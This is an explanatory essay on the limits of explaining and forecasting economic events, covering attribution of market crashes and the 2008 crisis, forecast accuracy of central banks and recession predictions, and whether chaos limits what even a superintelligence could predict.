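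On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%. The Next Web (November 2026), in "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...", reported that this left it about 12% below its October record, so it was already about 7% below the record the day before. Reuters (November 2026), in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", attributed the fall to investors' worries about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. The first two worries were long-standing, so they explain why the market was vulnerable better than they explain why it fell that day. The election result was new, but it came two days earlier. All three may have contributed, but listing them doesn't show how much the index would have fallen if one had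 been missing.

### A causal chain of thirty years

Explanations that reach further back need more causal links. In the subtitle of *Causes of the economic crisis*, Giorgio Szegö (2011) asks whether a butterfly in Brazil can destroy the Colosseum after 30 years. Szegö traced the 2008 crisis to the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, a US law that encourages banks to lend in the poorer neighbourhoods they serve. In this account, politicians exploited Fannie Mae and other government-sponsored mortgage companies from the 1990s. Interest rates then rose fivefold between 2003 and 2008, which cost three million households with adjustable-rate mortgages an extra $70 billion and triggered the crash.

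An explanation with many links can be unlikely even if each link is plausible. If five independent links are each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, collected evidence on several of the links in Szegö's explanation and reported in January 2011.

The link from the 1977 law is the weakest. Only 6% of high-cost loans, the Commission's stand-in for subprime loans, had any connection with the law. Loans that banks made under it were half as likely to default as similar loans in the same neighbourhoods from lenders it did not cover. If the law had forced banks into bad lending, their loans should have defaulted more often.

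The Commission concluded that Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2% of those whose loans the two companies had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those whose loans private firms had packaged into securities.

The timing of the trigger is also doubtful. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 1% in 2004 to 5.25% in 2006, but had cut it to 2% by the spring of 2008, months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Higher payments may have started some of the defaults. The Commission instead treated the collapse of house prices as the trigger, and blamed the size of the crisis on weak regulation, reckless lending and heavy borrowing by banks. Some investment banks had $40 of assets for every dollar of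 their own capital, so a 2.5% loss on those assets, which could have come from many sources, would have wiped out that capital.

Six of the Commission's ten members, all appointed by Democrats, supported its findings. Of the other four, Peter Wallison blamed government housing policy, as Szegö did. The remaining three objected that the majority's list of causes was too long, and pointed out that several other countries had housing bubbles too. The bubbles abroad also count against Szegö's argument, because Spain and Ireland had severe housing crashes without America's 1977 law. Lorenz's objection to blaming a single flap of a butterfly's wings applies equally to blaming a single law, so the butterfly comparison doesn't support Szegö's argument either.

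### Attribution by probabilities

Climate scientists have a way to assign responsibility without claiming that an event was impossible otherwise. They run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the human share of them, and count how often a heatwave occurs in each set. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance with the suspected cause and *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance without it, the attributable fraction is

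1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose a surprise rise in interest rates increases the chance of a crash in the following month from 1% to 4%. Out of every four crashes that follow such a rise, one would have been expected without it, so the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

The same rise in interest rates would be a poor basis for forecasting a crash, because 96% of months with such a rise pass without one. Assuming the rise never prevents a crash, it causes one in only about three of every 99 months that would otherwise have been calm. An event can therefore deserve most of the blame for a crash even though a crash was unlikely to follow it.

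Attributable fractions need not add up to 100%. If a crash has a 4% chance when banks have borrowed heavily and rates rise, but a 1% chance when either condition is missing, then the borrowing and the rise in rates each have an attributable fraction of 75%, for a total of 150%. Dividing the blame for the Flash Crash between Waddell & Reed and the market by percentage makes no sense if the crash needed both.

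Estimating such small probabilities takes many simulations. With 1,000 runs of each kind, there would be on average about 10 crashes without the event and 40 with it, and chance alone could put the estimated fraction anywhere from 50% to 88%. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the range narrows to between 73% and 77%. However, more runs do not correct a model that misrepresents how people behave.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a simulated market with a seller modelled on the one in the 2010 Flash Crash. Some of the 160 trials had a flash crash and others did not, although the seller and the rules were the same. In this model, the sale raised the odds of a crash without making it certain.

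Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, ran a simulated Bitcoin futures market 500 times. According to a statistical model fitted to the runs, weaker amplification from leverage would cut the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%, an attributable fraction of about 23%. But the 17.6% depended on assumptions about traders' behaviour that a language model had suggested from market data. When they drew the behaviour from broad random ranges instead, the crash rate was 0.8%. The behavioural assumptions therefore changed the crash rate by a factor of 22, far more than the estimated effect of weaker leverage amplification, and they rightly limit their causal claims to the simulator.

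Weather models are more trustworthy than models of market crashes because they rest on known physics and forecasters check them against the weather every day. Crashes are too rare for such checks. Traders also keep their programs secret and change them after every crash, so a model that reproduces the 2010 crash may be of little use for understanding the next one.

### Comparisons in place of simulations

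Without a trustworthy simulator, economists compare what happened with something real that the event did not affect. In an event study, they use a share's usual relationship with the market to predict how it would have moved that day without the event. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market and the market falls 2%, the predicted fall is 2.4%. If the share actually falls 6.4%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −4%. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, though other news about the company that day could still be the cause.

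A synthetic control does the same for a region or country over years. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) used one in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country in Spain. They combined other Spanish regions, about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid, into a weighted average that resembled the Basque economy before the violence. Basque output per person then fell about 10% below that average. They also tested the effect of terrorism with an event study of the 1998–99 ceasefire. Shares of companies with much of their business in the region did better than others when the truce became credible, and worse when it ended. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result more convincing.

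Both methods work poorly for a crash that hits everything at once, because nothing unaffected is left for comparison. They can still test particular explanations. If the election caused part of the Nasdaq's fall on 5 November 2026, shares in companies that depend on new American data centres should have fallen more than shares in AI companies that build mainly abroad, and the gap should have opened as the results came in. This comparison would measure the exposed companies' extra loss, but not how much the election lowered all share prices together.

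## How far ahead economic forecasts have worked

Forecasts are easier to test than explanations of a crash, because we can compare a forecast with what later happens but can't rerun the crash. A growth forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the historical average growth rate. The forecast horizon is how far ahead forecasts remain more accurate than that baseline.

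### Growth and inflation against simple baselines

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, measured how far ahead forecasts helped in the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly between 1996 and 2016. They divided the mean squared error of the average forecast from Consensus Economics' surveys of analysts by the variance of the outcomes, which is the mean squared error of always predicting the average outcome. In the median country, growth forecasts stopped helping after about two quarters and forecasts of consumer prices after three. By the test that works better in small samples, the horizon for growth ranged from one quarter in Japan and Canada to five in Italy.

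Even three quarters overstates how far ahead the price forecasts worked, because they covered inflation over a whole year, and part of that year had often already passed. Suppose prices normally rise by 0.5% a quarter but rose by 1.5% in the last one. The year that ends two quarters from now includes that quarter and three unknown ones. Assuming normal rises in those three gives a forecast of 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3%, which requires no skill but will usually be more accurate than the long-run average of 2%. Breitung and Knüppel infer that forecasts of quarterly inflation were useful only for the current quarter.

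The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) covers forecasts from 2015 to 2025. One of its baselines is a statistical model that predicts each variable from its last one or two values. In the first three rows below, a number above 1 means the Bank's typical error was smaller than the model's.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: model's error ÷ Bank's | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
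| Growth: model's error ÷ Bank's | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: model's error ÷ Bank's | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Bank's inflation error, 2015–19 (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bank's inflation error, 2022–25 (percentage points) | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The Bank forecast inflation and growth much more accurately than the simple model for the current quarter, when its staff could use surveys and monthly data. Its advantage was small a year ahead and gone two years ahead. The simple model forecast unemployment better up to a year ahead, partly because the government kept extending its pandemic support for jobs. Outside forecasters were about as accurate as the Bank. The simple model's inflation forecasts were also badly wrong after the pandemic, so a forecaster could match or beat them and still miss by several percentage points.

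The accuracy of the European Central Bank's forecasts has varied with the period. According to the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts for 2025 were very accurate. Then war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices jumped. By June 2026 the ECB expected second-quarter inflation to be 1.5 percentage points higher than it had forecast a year earlier. Adrian Page (2024) found in *The performance of Eurosystem/ECB staff projections for economic growth* that the ECB's growth forecasts since 2022 had been very reliable in the very short term but tended to be too optimistic a year ahead, partly because monetary policy turned out tighter than assumed.

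### Recessions a year ahead

Forecasters do worst when the economy turns. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, counted 153 recessions, meaning years of falling output, in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They then checked how many of them forecasters had missed by predicting growth instead:

| Recessions missed, out of 153 | April of the year before | October of the year before | April of the same year | October of the same year |
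|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasters' average | 148 | 139 | 69 | 35 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 147 | 136 | 72 | 40 |

In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3% growth. In October of the recession year, private forecasters still expected growth in 35 cases.

In April, private forecasters almost never predicted a recession for the following year, so false alarms were rare too. Of the 13 recessions they predicted, 5 happened, or about 38%. Only about 12% of all years in the sample were recessions, so a recession was more likely than usual when forecasters predicted one.

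An and colleagues suggest that forecasters underestimate recessions either because they lack the information or because they fear that a false alarm will damage their reputation more than a correct one will improve it. They lean towards the first explanation because forecasters underestimated booms as well. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. This evidence is not decisive, since forecasters who fear standing out from the crowd would also understate both booms and recessions. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis hardly changed the results.

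The economist Andrew Brigden later found that the IMF had forecast only 111 slumps by the spring of the year in which each occurred, less than a quarter of the total (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). In An and colleagues' sample, it had forecast just over half by then. Brigden's count includes very small economies such as Nauru, so the choice of countries may explain part of the gap.

### Where the errors come from

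A forecast can fail because the forecaster mismeasured current conditions, used a wrong model, could not foresee a later shock, or changed people's behaviour by publishing the forecast.

Current economic growth is hard to measure. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, first reported that euro-area output had grown by 0.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and later that it had shrunk by 0.2%. The revision came from a 12.1% fall in Irish output, which reflected the activities of multinational companies and had little to do with Ireland's domestic economy. Since August 2021, the Bank of England's typical error in forecasting UK growth over the year to the current quarter has been 0.5 percentage points when measured against the first official figures, but 1.4 points against revised ones.

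The Bank tried to separate shocks from faults in its models. In August 2021 it had expected inflation to peak at 4% and then fall. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. Staff recalculated the forecast with actual energy prices, which accounted for about 4 of the 8.2 points. Unexpectedly high export prices abroad explained almost 1 more point under the Bank's usual assumptions. They may have added another 2 because the model underestimated how quickly and fully firms would pass on higher costs.

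The division is not exact, because staff used a model they had improved after the crisis for the energy calculation. The 2021 model might have underestimated inflation even with the right energy prices, so some of those 4 points may also be due to errors in the model.

The evidence against the model is stronger for the period after the peak. Energy prices fell further than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022. That should have made inflation two years later lower than the Bank predicted, but it was higher. The Bank's main explanation is that high inflation led workers to expect more of it and win larger pay rises, which raised prices again.

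People's reactions to a forecast can also make it wrong. A central bank that foresees high inflation may raise interest rates and prevent it. Publication can also make an outcome worse. Suppose output would fall by 2% if nobody published a forecast, and that each 1% fall people read about makes them cut spending by a further 0.4% of output. A forecast of a 2% fall then produces a fall of 2.8%. A forecast of 3.33% comes true:

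2 + 0.4 × 3.33 = 3.33

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecast of this kind exists if reactions change smoothly with the forecast and stay within bounds. But the forecaster has to know the reaction, and some reactions are abrupt. If a recession will happen unless the government acts, and the government acts only when it reads a forecast of recession, every published forecast will be wrong. In Bouchaud's restaurant, by contrast, if guests relied on a published forecast when the price was 25 euros, either a forecast of a full room or a forecast of an empty one would come true.

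### Poor forecasts without chaos

A short forecast horizon does not require chaos or path dependence. Let *g*<sub>t</sub> be the gap between growth in quarter *t* and its long-run average, and let *e*<sub>t</sub> be a random shock:

*g*<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 *g*<sub>t−1</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub>

Even forecasts made with exact knowledge of this equation have a mean squared error of 75% of the variance one quarter ahead, 94% two quarters ahead and 98% three quarters ahead. Twenty years of data would not be enough to distinguish the three-quarter forecasts from always predicting the average. The forecast record would look much like the one Breitung and Knüppel found, even though this economy is ergodic and has no sensitive dependence or lock-in.

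Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, note that unpredictability can come from chaos or from interactions that amplify some disturbances and damp others. In the second case, a researcher may know the overall odds but not how strongly the system will respond to a particular event. The Music Lab's hits were hard to predict because listeners influenced one another, and such influence can make outcomes unpredictable without chaos.

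The Bank of England's inflation forecast errors before the pandemic grew from 0.1 to 0.6 points within a year and then levelled off. Both a chaotic system and the equation above would produce this pattern. Angelidis and colleagues cite a convention that forecasts of a chaotic system are useful for at most two or three Lyapunov times. Using this convention to infer from a horizon of two or three quarters that the economy's Lyapunov time is one quarter would be circular, because the convention already assumes chaos. Evidence for chaos would have to show that small errors grow exponentially and that the horizon lengthens with better measurement as the logarithmic formula predicts.

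Evidence for path dependence has to come from comparing long-run outcomes after different histories, and a two-year forecast provides little information about those outcomes.

### What remains predictable

The historical average is hard to beat partly because average growth is fairly predictable. US growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run average by about 2.5 percentage points. If these variations are independent, average growth over a decade typically differs by only 2.5/√10, or about 0.8 percentage points. The level of output after ten years is less certain, with a typical error of 2.5 × √10, or about 8%. The average can also shift. During the 2010s, for example, the Bank of England persistently overestimated the trend in productivity.

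Large price movements cluster in time, so their size is easier to forecast than their direction. In *Answering the Skeptics* (1998), Andersen and Bollerslev tested standard volatility models on the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the Japanese yen. The models explained 40–50% of the variation in daily volatility, as measured from prices at five-minute intervals. Such forecasts help a bank decide how much capital to hold against losses, but not whether to buy or sell.

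Some technology costs follow a regular path for decades. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. At 20% per doubling, ten doublings multiply the cost by 0.8<sup>10</sup>, a fall of 89%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the method on 51 products and processes. They made forecasts using only data available at earlier dates and found that the errors roughly matched the method's predicted error bands.

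Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, derived such a band for a simpler forecast in which costs fall at a steady average rate per year. If the yearly change has a standard deviation of σ and the forecaster has *m* years of past changes, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of cost after τ years is

σ √(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With σ at 10%, 25 years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives 0.37. The actual cost should be within a factor of about 1.45 of the forecast two times out of three.

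The record for solar power shows how inaccurate forecasts can be when the method is poor. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Experience curves also have limits, because they require a forecast of production and because technologies with long cost records tend to be those that succeeded.

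Market shares also become predictable once a standard has locked in. In 1910 someone could have safely predicted that for decades most new English-language typewriters would have QWERTY keyboards. The greater risk is that people stop needing the product. Windows kept about 90% of the personal computer market through the 2000s, and Microsoft could have forecast that share accurately without foreseeing that people would start doing much of their computing on phones.

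### Odds and scenarios

Weather services run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting states, a method called ensemble forecasting. If 30% of the runs produce rain after correction for any known bias in the model, they can announce a 30% chance of rain. Economists more often publish one central number, which can hide how likely other outcomes are.

Suppose an economy has a 70% chance of growing by 3% and a 30% chance of shrinking by 2%. The mean forecast is

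0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.5%

A forecast of 1.5% has the smallest mean squared error of any single number, even though growth will never be 1.5%. Its typical error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 for a forecast of 3%. A forecaster who knew the odds exactly and announced 1.5% every year would miss every recession by An and colleagues' measure. Their count is therefore a fair criticism of central forecasts but weaker evidence of whether forecasters understood the risks.

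The Bank of England's central forecast is the most likely outcome. If there is a 70% chance of 3% growth and a 30% chance of a recession with growth of −2%, the central forecast is 3%. Over many such forecasts, it would be exactly right 70% of the time and 5 points too high the rest of the time. It would be 1.5 points too high on average, so it would fail a standard test for bias. Publishing the probabilities avoids this problem, and anyone can later check whether recessions followed about 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance of one.

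Scenarios describe several possible futures without saying how likely each is. In June 2026 the ECB's baseline for inflation in 2027 was 2.3%, while its alternatives ranged from 1.8%, if oil prices fell quickly, to 5.3% in a severe scenario that combined very high energy prices with a strong response from wages and other prices. A bank can use the 5.3% figure to check whether it would survive, but nobody can score the scenario afterwards without a probability.

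Agreement between forecasters is a poor guide to uncertainty. The ECB's baseline and five other forecasts published between April and June 2026 all put 2027 inflation between 2.1% and 2.4%. The forecasters had similar information, and a later shock could make all six forecasts wrong.

### Forecasting with simulated firms and households

Agent-based models simulate many separate firms and households instead of a few typical ones. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built one for Austria with millions of simulated people and firms. They described it as the first agent-based model that could compete with standard models in forecasting the main economic variables. This is an advance for a type of model that economists had mostly used to explain the past, but it does not show that agent-based models forecast better in general.

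Detailed models have an advantage when a shock hits some industries much harder than others. In the spring of 2020, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues used a model of supply links between British industries to predict that second-quarter output would be 21.5% below its pre-pandemic level (*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, 2022). The first official estimate put the fall at 22.1%, while the Bank of England had published a scenario of about 30%. The lockdown was already under way, so the model only had to trace the effects of a known shock. A single accurate forecast could also be partly due to luck.

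### Why weather forecasts have improved more

Weather forecasts have improved steadily even though the atmosphere is a chaotic system. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years before. More recently, Google DeepMind's AI model has made three-day hurricane forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (AFP, November 2026).

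These gains do not remove the limit of roughly two weeks that Palmer described. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) reports that Selz and Craig found tiny disturbances grew much more slowly in an AI weather model than in the real atmosphere. This mattered little in practice at the time, because errors in measuring the atmosphere were much larger. Better measurements could therefore still lengthen forecasts, but an AI model that underestimates the butterfly effect may make them look more certain than they should.

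Economic forecasts, like models of crashes, can also be checked far less often than weather forecasts. A weather service that issues two forecasts a day makes about 7,300 in ten years. The Bank of England's evaluation covers 43 quarterly rounds of forecasts, and only five of the three-year forecasts made since August 2021 were old enough to judge. An economy's tax rules, technologies and habits also change over ten years, while the laws of physics stay the same. Economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also affect what they predict.

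*How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* notes that meteorologists normally publish nothing beyond the point where a forecast is no more accurate than the average. Economists agree little on where that point lies in their own field. Central banks routinely publish figures for three years ahead. Breitung and Knüppel suggest treating the later years as scenarios that show how parts of the economy affect one another.

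### Whether greater intelligence could overcome the limits

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits the predictions of any intelligence, however much computing power it has. AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table. Three round disks with a radius of 2 cm stand 5 cm apart, and each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom (10<sup>−10</sup> metres) has grown to

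5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres ≈ 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out much more precise starting conditions.

Critics accept the limit but argue that someone who can keep correcting a system does not need a long forecast. A pinball player who could correct the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after every bounce would face an error of only about 0.5 mm at the next one. Engineers can hold a pendulum upright by vibrating its pivot rapidly, without predicting its motion far ahead. Critics add that humans face the same chaos and still carry out long-term plans. AI Impacts itself points out that professional pinball players avoid the disks and send the ball along ramps where they can predict its path.

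Heninger and Johnson's claim is compatible with much of this. They accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable, and claim only that there is a low limit to how good anyone can get at some skills, such as predicting people well enough to control them precisely over a long period. The remaining disagreement is about how often success depends on a forecast that nobody can make.

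Correcting an error quickly works only if the correction takes effect before the error grows too large. A currency trader can reverse a bad decision in seconds. The Bank of England can change its interest rate eight times a year, but a change takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices. The Bank's inflation forecasts lose most of their advantage over a simple model when they look that far ahead.
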